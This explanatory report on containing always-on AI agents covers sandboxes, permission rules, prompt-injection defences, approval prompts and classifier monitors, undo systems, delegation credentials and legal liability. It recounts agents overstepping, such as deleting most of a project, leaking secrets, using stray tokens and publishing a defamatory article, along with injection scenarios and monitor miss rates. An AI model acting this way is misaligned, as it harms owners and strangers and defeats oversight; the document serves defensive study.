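| Always-on agent with email, a browser, commands and lasting memory | The agent leaks data, deletes files and misleads other people for days before anyone notices | Only in part |

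## Limits set outside the model: sandboxes, permission rules, approval and undo

An owner can try to limit an agent's dangerous permissions by instructing the model, but the model can misread, lose or ignore the instructions. Software outside the model can enforce a limit regardless of the model's output. Sandboxes and permission rules block actions in advance, approval prompts leave the decision to a person, and undo lets the owner reverse a change afterwards.

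### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The owner or the harness's developer lists the folders the agent may read, the folders it may change and the addresses it may contact. When a program in the sandbox tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system checks the attempt against the list. This includes scripts the agent has just written, so nobody has to work out beforehand what they will do.

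An agent needs limits on both file access and network access. Suppose a coding agent can open only one project folder but can contact any address. It can't delete the owner's photographs, but if the folder contains a password, it can send the password to a stranger. If the agent instead has no network connection but can change the whole home folder, it can't send the password to anyone, but it can delete the photographs.

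Even together, the two limits don't protect what is inside the sandbox. A coding agent has to be able to change its project, so it can also ruin the project. An agent that answers email needs a connection to the mail server and a credential, and the sandbox can't block only the emails the user wouldn't want sent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, misusing files. Of the reports that described actual harm or a working attack, 42% involved files outside the project folder. A sandbox limited to that folder could have prevented many of these cases.

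The main drawback of sandboxes is upkeep. Programs often need files outside the project, and Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors. Some harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and users who see this offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

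This may explain why many coding agents don't require a sandbox. Of the six that Zhong and colleagues compared, OpenCode had none, and Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot had theirs off by default. Codex and Cursor had theirs on by default but could fall back to running a command without it.

A sandbox can also fail because of a bug or a wrong setting. In 2026, agents being tested at AI companies reached real outside systems despite limits meant to contain them. Owners therefore have good reason to keep unnecessary credentials out of a sandbox.

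### Permission rules for each task

A permission rule applies to a particular action. Before the harness carries out a tool call, a separate program checks the call and its details against a list of rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. A rule can let an agent email two named colleagues and nobody else. A sandbox can't make that distinction when all the messages go through the same mail server.

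Fixed rules suit an agent with a fixed job, but for a general assistant they tend to be either too loose to prevent harm or too strict for the next task. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies were one cause in 130 of their 290 reports. In one, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Progent, a system from 2025, applies least privilege to each task instead. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that it generates rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Parkinson and colleagues add that Progent can narrow these rules automatically but needs approval to widen them. If a user asked an agent to comment on issue 745, the rules could allow the commenting tool only with that issue number.

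According to Yan, MiniScope reconstructs the hierarchy of an online service's permissions from its OAuth settings. This could help keep an agent that only reads Gmail from getting permission to modify it, but MiniScope can't add a narrower permission if the service doesn't offer one.

Deriving the right rules from a request in ordinary language is difficult. People leave out details, and if the software looks for them in the agent's context, a stranger's text may influence the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the context and working out a new policy for each request. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned.

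A permission rule that is too broad will allow an action it should block every time the agent attempts it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of the enforcement methods dealt with mistakes in writing the policy, and that none of the papers on access control addressed well-meant actions that the user hadn't requested.

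### Keeping strangers' text from choosing actions

CaMeL, another 2025 system, takes a different approach to prompt injection. It lets a model read a stranger's text but doesn't let that text choose what the agent does. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe the main parts:

1. A privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a short program for the task.
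2. A second, quarantined model handles untrusted data, such as the text of an email.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, enforces rules about what it may do with each piece of data.

Suppose a user asks this system to summarise the morning's email, which again includes a stranger's request for a tax document. The privileged model has already written a program that fetches the messages, summarises them and shows the result. The stranger's request reaches only the quarantined model, so it can distort the summary but can't add a step that sends the document.

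If the user wants the agent to answer the messages, the program has to include a step that sends replies. The reply address may then come from a stranger's email, and protection depends on the rules for using that address.

Jing notes that CaMeL's developers claim provable security. Such a proof covers what the rules forbid, but it can't establish that the privileged model interpreted the user's request correctly. CaMeL's approach of writing the program in advance also works well for a summary, but less well when the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

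Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL also needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". A browser agent often has only clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about clicks that picks out purchases. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, where a purchase is easier to recognise.

Rules can also follow information through several agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which labels each agent, tool and database and records how information moves among them. A rule can then block a path from an untrusted web page to a payment tool, even if the information passes through another agent.

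Ji and colleagues, who developed SEAgent, found in their own tests that no attack succeeded against it and that it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. They also found that IsolateGPT, a competing system that puts a separate model in charge of each tool, reduced task success by up to 34%. In their threat model, tools are trustworthy and agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them, so the 0% attack success rate doesn't measure how often agents overstep without an attacker.

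### Permissions that expand and contract

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed letting an agent draw on a limited budget for temporary permissions, in an attempt to avoid choosing one permanent set. The owner sets a small baseline of permissions that the agent always has and an outer limit on what it may request. Each extra permission is a lease, which in their example lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing.

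The system charges the agent for as long as it holds a permission. The base rate is one unit a minute for reading and three for writing, and a multiplier rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which are untrusted text, and now has to repair a program. The charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. The charge for reading and changing it is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because the agent can now also alter something public. A small surcharge for repeated requests brings this to 14.

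If the agent reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for six more, it uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The agent sees these amounts while it plans, so it has a reason to request write access late and return it early.

The software that issues the permissions withdraws them when the lease ends or the budget runs out, even if the agent ignores the prices. This puts a firm limit on how much extra permission an agent can hold. If *e* is the total basic price of its extra permissions, *b* the budget at the start, *r* the refill per minute and Δ any additions the owner approves, then over *t* minutes:

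∫ *e* d*t* ≤ *b* + *rt* + Δ

The limit for one hour is 900 units, given a full budget of 600, a refill of five a minute and no additions. That is enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour, though the multiplier usually makes the real limit lower.

The formula limits how long an agent holds permissions but not the harm it does with them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that leaking a secret takes seconds. In their simulated attack, an injected instruction led the agent to gain access to eight private code repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The ban on combining private data, untrusted text and outside communication stopped the agent from publishing them, regardless of how much of the budget remained.

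The prices are illustrative, and the proposal requires every credential to go through the issuing software. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, so a budget would not have restrained it.

### Combining rules with a sandbox

Jing measured how much a policy layer and a sandbox each contribute. The design follows separation of duties, an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate checks it against 17 rules, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software rather than a language model. Each approval covers the exact file the gate checked and works only once.

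The benchmark has 313 cases, including ordinary work, openly dangerous commands and disguised ones. The attack figures below come from disguised commands, 117 of which could run.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks only the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full policy layer, no sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
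| Full policy layer and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Adding the sandbox to the full policy layer cut successful attacks by three quarters. It also accounted for all the refusals, which affected six of 54 ordinary tasks. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox didn't, so an owner could probably avoid some of these refusals by allowing the same folders in both.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is a coincidence, because the simulation had predicted 3.0% for those 66 attacks and none of its predicted successes was among the five. Three of the five deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox was supposed to allow changes. One was a real failure of the sandbox's boundary, and leftover test files made the fifth result unreliable.

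Running the same commands with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence of its effect. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the sandbox stopped a command that went ahead without it. No command went ahead with the sandbox on but was stopped with it off.

Jing also tested whether a prompt could replace the gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times, with instructions to require approval before anything dangerous. They gave a usable answer in 2,164 of the 2,250 attempts. The models let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks.

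In that figure, a reply asking for approval counted as letting the action through, because Jing assumed that no person was present and that the agent would approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of its judgments, yet the study recorded it as permitting every attack. The models would have done better with an attentive person answering. The gate's results use the same assumption but come from a different set of cases, so the comparison is only approximate.

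The models' inconsistency is a stronger argument for fixed rules. Each model judged each case five times, and all five judgments agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A fixed rule always gives the same answer, though that answer can be wrong. Jing worked alone on one Windows computer, and other attacks or sandboxes could produce quite different rates.

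### Why people wave prompts through

An approval prompt lets a person stop any action they recognise as wrong, including a mistake that no rule covers. Each prompt delays the agent and takes the person's attention. This safeguard fails when the person stops reading the prompts or can't tell from them what an action will do.

Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Neither figure alone proves carelessness, since a careful person would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely.

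A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what appeared to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

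The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. They may have been less careful than usual because the environment was artificial and none of their own files were at risk, but that doesn't explain the decline. Asking for approval more often gives a person more chances to catch a mistake, but it also makes them less likely to catch one at each prompt.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues examined, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough to decide. Some reports involved both.

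### Auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on several paid plans in August. A separate model, the classifier, decides whether to block an action. It checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions, but not file reads or edits to files inside the project, because the owner can review the edits later.

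The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results from tools, which might contain a stranger's instructions. A fast first check tends to block unclear cases. A slower second check, which reasons before deciding, reviews only the actions that the first one flagged.

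Anthropic tested the two checks on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go too far. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Together, the two checks blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. The second check makes auto mode bearable to use, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have blocked.

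With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach, so an occasional wrong refusal doesn't end a long task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

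In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiment's result.

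Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people use it for longer tasks, but it has published both favorable and unfavorable results for auto mode. Anthropic says the mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Auto mode also depends on models more than a sandbox does, because its classifier is a model.

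### Rules people write themselves

In August 2026, Yan tested whether letting users decide in advance what an agent may do would solve the problem of repeated prompts. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, an airport trip and related errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

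Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
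| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the model-screened group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

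Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. When the overreaching actions came up, the "ask" rules produced 199 prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreaching actions went ahead automatically under "allow".

Part of the high approval rate could be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. But this can't account for the whole difference, because when automatic actions are included, the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with their own rules, compared with 12 of the 34 who approved every action. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already been careful, though the study didn't test this.

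In the model-screened group, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Better detection is therefore of limited use if the person making the final decision isn't reading closely.

Approving an overreaching action wasn't always a mistake, however. Yan counted any action the assigned task didn't require as overreach, but a traveller might welcome an offer of $12 insurance. The study therefore measures how well people held the agent to its task, not how much harm they prevented. Participants had nothing real at stake, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that self-written rules protect people who leave most decisions for later.

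### Undo

Undo can reverse a mistake that nobody recognised in advance. A snapshot saves an earlier state that can be restored. Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the owner accepts them. Delayed deletion, which Railway adopted for its API after the PocketOS incident, leaves time to cancel.

Programmers already use Git to record versions of a project, but it protects less than they might expect. It doesn't cover files outside the project or files the owner has set it to ignore, which often contain passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harm with a known outcome could not be fully undone.

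YoloFS is a Linux file system built to make undo more complete. An agent can edit and delete files as usual, but YoloFS stores the changes separately from the user's original files. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a program meant to tidy the layout of code also deleted two documents. Claude Code noticed the deletions in the list of changes and restored the earlier snapshot. It undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks this way, without being told to look for any.

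In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. One installation script replaced the project's settings, and Claude Code judged the new settings safe. The real files were still unchanged, so a user could have rejected the result.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. The tasks were single operations such as copying a file, so the results don't show how much time people would save on longer work. Such systems need not be slow. YoloFS slowed reading and writing by no more than about 2% in a test on a large file, and Rashidi describes another system, DeltaBox, that saves or restores a state in a few milliseconds.

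The burden falls mainly on the person who reviews the changes at the end. They make one decision instead of dozens, and they can see what happened to the files instead of guessing what a command will do. But someone who has learned to click through prompts may accept a long list of changes just as quickly. Zhong and colleagues used an automated program to answer the prompts in their tests, so they didn't measure how well people review changes.

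Undo doesn't help with leaked secrets or sent emails. YoloFS therefore requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files, which brings back some of the approval prompts. An email agent can save its replies as drafts for the owner to send, but an owner who wants replies sent overnight has to let the agent send them.

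## Showing whom an agent acts for, and who is responsible

Sandboxes, permission rules and undo all work on the owner's side, where the shop, bank or stranger dealing with the agent can't see them. An ordinary login doesn't show the service that an agent is acting, who sent it or what that person allowed. A shop can't respect a $40 spending limit that exists only in the owner's instructions, and if the shop and the owner later dispute an order, the shop has no record of what the owner approved.

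### A credential for one purchase

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a credential that would let a service check all three things. It extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The usual ID token identifies the user, an agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its limitations, and a new delegation token links the two and sets out what the user allows.

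Suppose a woman wants her agent to buy a printer cartridge from one shop for at most $40.

1. She signs in to an OpenID provider, such as Google, which issues her ID token.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, which can then confirm the agent's identity to others.
3. She describes the errand in ordinary words. A language model turns this into exact rules (this shop, one order, printer supplies, no more than $40, valid until midnight), and she checks them.
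4. She signs a delegation token containing the rules, a digital fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, and an address where the shop can check whether she has revoked it. The signature depends on a secret key, so if anyone changes $40 to $400, it no longer matches.
5. The agent chooses a $34 cartridge and presents the tokens. The shop's software checks the signature, the expiry time, the revocation address and the order itself, then charges the card that she has stored with the shop.
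6. The shop keeps the token with the order, as a record of what she authorized.

The shop refuses if the agent tries to buy a $55 cartridge, whatever led the model to choose it. If she revokes the token at noon, the shop also refuses any later order, but revoking it doesn't cancel orders already accepted.

The agent could still buy the wrong cartridge for $34. It could also bypass the procedure if it had her shop password and the shop accepted passwords from agents. The signing key needs protection too, because if it is in a file on the computer where the agent runs with her privileges, the agent could sign a new token for itself.

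South and colleagues acknowledge that users may also have to authorize the agent separately at each service, and that the OpenID provider could learn which services the agent visits. An alternative called verifiable credentials lets the holder reveal only the facts a service needs, but developers would have to rebuild features such as revocation that OpenID Connect already supports well. South and colleagues leave for later work the question of how reliably a model can turn ordinary language into rules.

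### What is in use and what is still a draft

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or bot sends to a website to give its name. Any program can leave out its real name or give another program's name instead.

A signed web request is harder to fake. The company running the agent publishes one key and signs each request with a matching secret key. The website can use the published key to check who sent the request and that nobody altered the signed parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024, and a working group began drafting rules for bots in 2025. That year, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was checking such signatures.

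These signatures identify the company that runs the agent, but not the user or what the user allowed the agent to do. They also help less with a personal agent such as OpenClaw. Its owner can create a key, but a website that has never seen the key has no reason to trust it.

Payment mandates, the signed records in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, record the user's permission for a purchase. The user signs the exact basket if they are present, or signs an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, if the agent will shop later. A vague advance instruction is weaker evidence of what the user permitted. For example, a signed request for "cheap eggs" wouldn't show whether the user wanted to buy them or only to know the price.

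The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft discusses how organisations should identify and control agents that can access their systems, and outlines a possible project, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since summarised them and accepts further comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. This work could lead to useful guidance for companies, but it is not yet a standard that a shop could require.

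| Method | What the service learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the software calls itself | In wide use, but unverified |
| OAuth token | The account, the program and its scopes | In wide use |
| Signed web request | Which company's agent sent it | In use at some companies, under rules that began as drafts in 2025 |
| Payment mandate | What the user agreed to buy | Published protocol, useful only where shops and payment companies adopt it |
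| Delegation token | The user, the agent and the limits of the task | Research proposal |

### Personhood credentials

Whether one person is running a thousand agents may matter more to a website than who owns each one. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a way to limit this without collecting names. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then gives them one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track a person.

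If Moltbook had allowed three agents per credential, its 17,000 owners could have registered at most 51,000 agents, not 1.5 million. But the credential shows only that a person is behind an account, not that they are the one typing. Its holder could lend it to an agent or sell it to a spammer. South and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a delegation token, so that a website could admit an agent acting for a verified person.

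Critics object that even a well-designed credential could make the internet less private. The issuer may have to examine identity papers or scan faces or eyes, and people have to trust it to delete what it collects. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to prove they were human, to stop collecting data in Spain. If many websites required a credential, a government that issued credentials could also silence critics by denying them one.

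The same requirement would exclude people without identity papers, such as some refugees, and people who can't use the necessary phone or scanner. Having several issuers would give people alternatives but weaken the limit, since someone with credentials from five issuers could register 15 agents on a site that allowed three per credential. Personhood credentials therefore make most sense for narrow purposes such as capping accounts or counting votes, where duplicates cause the harm and a website can offer an alternative to people without a credential. They are much harder to justify as a condition for reading or posting at all.

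### Agency law and electronic agents

Agency law already has rules for people (principals) who act through others (agents). A principal is bound by what an agent does with actual authority, meaning what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. A principal can also be bound by apparent authority, when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. For example, if a shop owner lets an assistant order stock for years and then privately forbids it, a supplier who hasn't heard about the change can usually still hold the owner to the next order.

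Because a program isn't a legal person, these rules don't apply to it directly, and nobody can sue it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that the American definition of agency also requires the agent to consent to act for the principal. A program can't legally consent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) rejects legal personhood for AI agents but uses agency law to guide how developers should train them.

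Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses it as a guide. In his example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months with $100,000, without saying which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often. These ideas come mostly from common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that they omit civil law and other legal traditions.

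Courts have instead tended to treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it. In a Canadian case that South and colleagues discuss, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal decided in 2024 that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible.

American contract law had rules for "electronic agents" long before language models existed. According to South and colleagues, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The act allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts such contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

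Neither statute clearly settles what happens when an agent breaks its owner's instructions. The Uniform Act gives some relief to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 with no chance to correct it, but that doesn't obviously help a buyer whose own agent made the mistake. A seller who saw only a normal order has a good argument for keeping the sale, because the buyer chose the agent and gave it the login. A seller who had received a signed $40 limit, however, could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's authority to spend $55.

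Few statutes require an agent to disclose that it is an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's law on undisclosed bots, in force since 2019, applies only to deception meant to sell something or influence a vote.

### Amazon against Perplexity

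A user can authorize an agent that a website's owner doesn't want. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop in the user's own Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. The browser on the user's device then contacts Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't welcome in the store, and Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

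Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the primary federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It argued that a website's owner must be able to decide which agents enter password-protected parts of the site. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon called such agents "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive". Perplexity replied that users should be free to choose their own AI. It also accused Amazon of trying to keep out agents because they don't look at advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

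Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, on 9 March 2026. She found that Amazon hadn't authorized Perplexity's access and that the users' permission made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She relied on *Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that she ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, but the appeals court suspended her injunction during the appeal.

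On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. It held that the assistant was a tool and that the user, whose browser contacted Amazon, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI. They limited the decision to the facts before them and left other claims open, including those under Amazon's terms of service.

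Perplexity won because the court found that it hadn't accessed Amazon at all, so the decision doesn't mean that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. A case against a company whose own servers contact the website would be closer to *Power Ventures*, where users' permission wasn't enough. Ropes & Gray also point to an earlier dispute in which the company hiQ won on the hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

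The ruling may also have moved some of the legal risk to users. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the blog's host, Eric Goldman, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers, most of whom have probably never read Amazon's terms. But he sees a case for enforcing a refusal as clear as Amazon's, since websites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors.

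Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

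Amazon then amended its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's new allegation that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* reported on 1 December that, in the latest ruling, the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them. Because the appeal depended on which machine contacted Amazon, the same assistant could be lawful on one device and not on another.

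### Who should answer for a defamatory article

Suppose an agent publishes an article its owner hasn't read, and the article falsely accuses a named person of fraud. Under American law, the person accused generally has to prove that someone published a false statement of fact and was at fault. For a private person, proving negligence is usually enough. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The agent can't be at fault in law, so the court has to look for fault among the people and companies behind it. Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem. For example, PocketOS lost its database through a combination of a model's guess, a coding agent's access, a misplaced token and a cloud company's design.

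The owner is the most obvious person to hold responsible, because they chose the agent's goal and gave it somewhere to publish. Kolt cites a rule of agency law that makes principals liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, supervising or controlling an agent. By analogy, the owner of the agent that published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh would have trouble showing reasonable care, because they had told it to blog often and reply without asking. A public figure would have a harder case against such an owner, since an owner who never read the article didn't know it was false. An owner who had only asked the agent to book a restaurant would also have a strong defence, because nobody would expect that request to lead to an article.

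Kolt warns that if liability depends on how closely owners control their agents, owners can escape it by supervising them less. California law now partly prevents this. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove their case, including fault.

The agent's developer can prevent some harm more easily than its users can. If the harness requires approval before anything goes on a public website, every user gets that protection without having to think of it. But OpenClaw's developers give their software away and can't see what other people's copies are doing. Product liability law offers little help, because it mostly covers injuries and damaged property. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December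 2026, also covers software and the loss of personal data. A family could use it if a defective commercial agent wiped their photographs, but it doesn't cover damage to a reputation, and it exempts free software supplied outside a business.

Model providers have the money to compensate victims and can train models not to invent accusations, but they can be hard to hold liable. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and didn't believe the claim. Readers of an agent's blog would see no such warnings, which would weaken that part of the defence. But the victim would still have to show that the provider was at fault, and might not know which model wrote the article. The operator in Shambaugh's case had switched between several companies'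 models.

The service hosting the blog can remove the article fastest. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects the host from liability for what others post, even after a complaint. Whether that protection extends to a company whose model wrote the text is unsettled. European hosts have a stronger reason to act, since they can lose their protection if they know about illegal content and leave it up. If hosts were liable before anyone complained, they would probably block many honest agents, because they can't tell which accusations are true.

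Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. By that test, an owner who lets an agent act unsupervised among strangers should usually be liable first. The developer's share should grow if the agent did something its user hadn't asked for and couldn't have expected. The model provider's share should grow if the provider knew about the fault and released the model anyway. The host should act once it receives a credible complaint.

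None of this helps a victim who, like Shambaugh, can't identify the owner. If the host had required a delegation token linked to a verified person, it could have kept the owner's name private and disclosed it only to a court.
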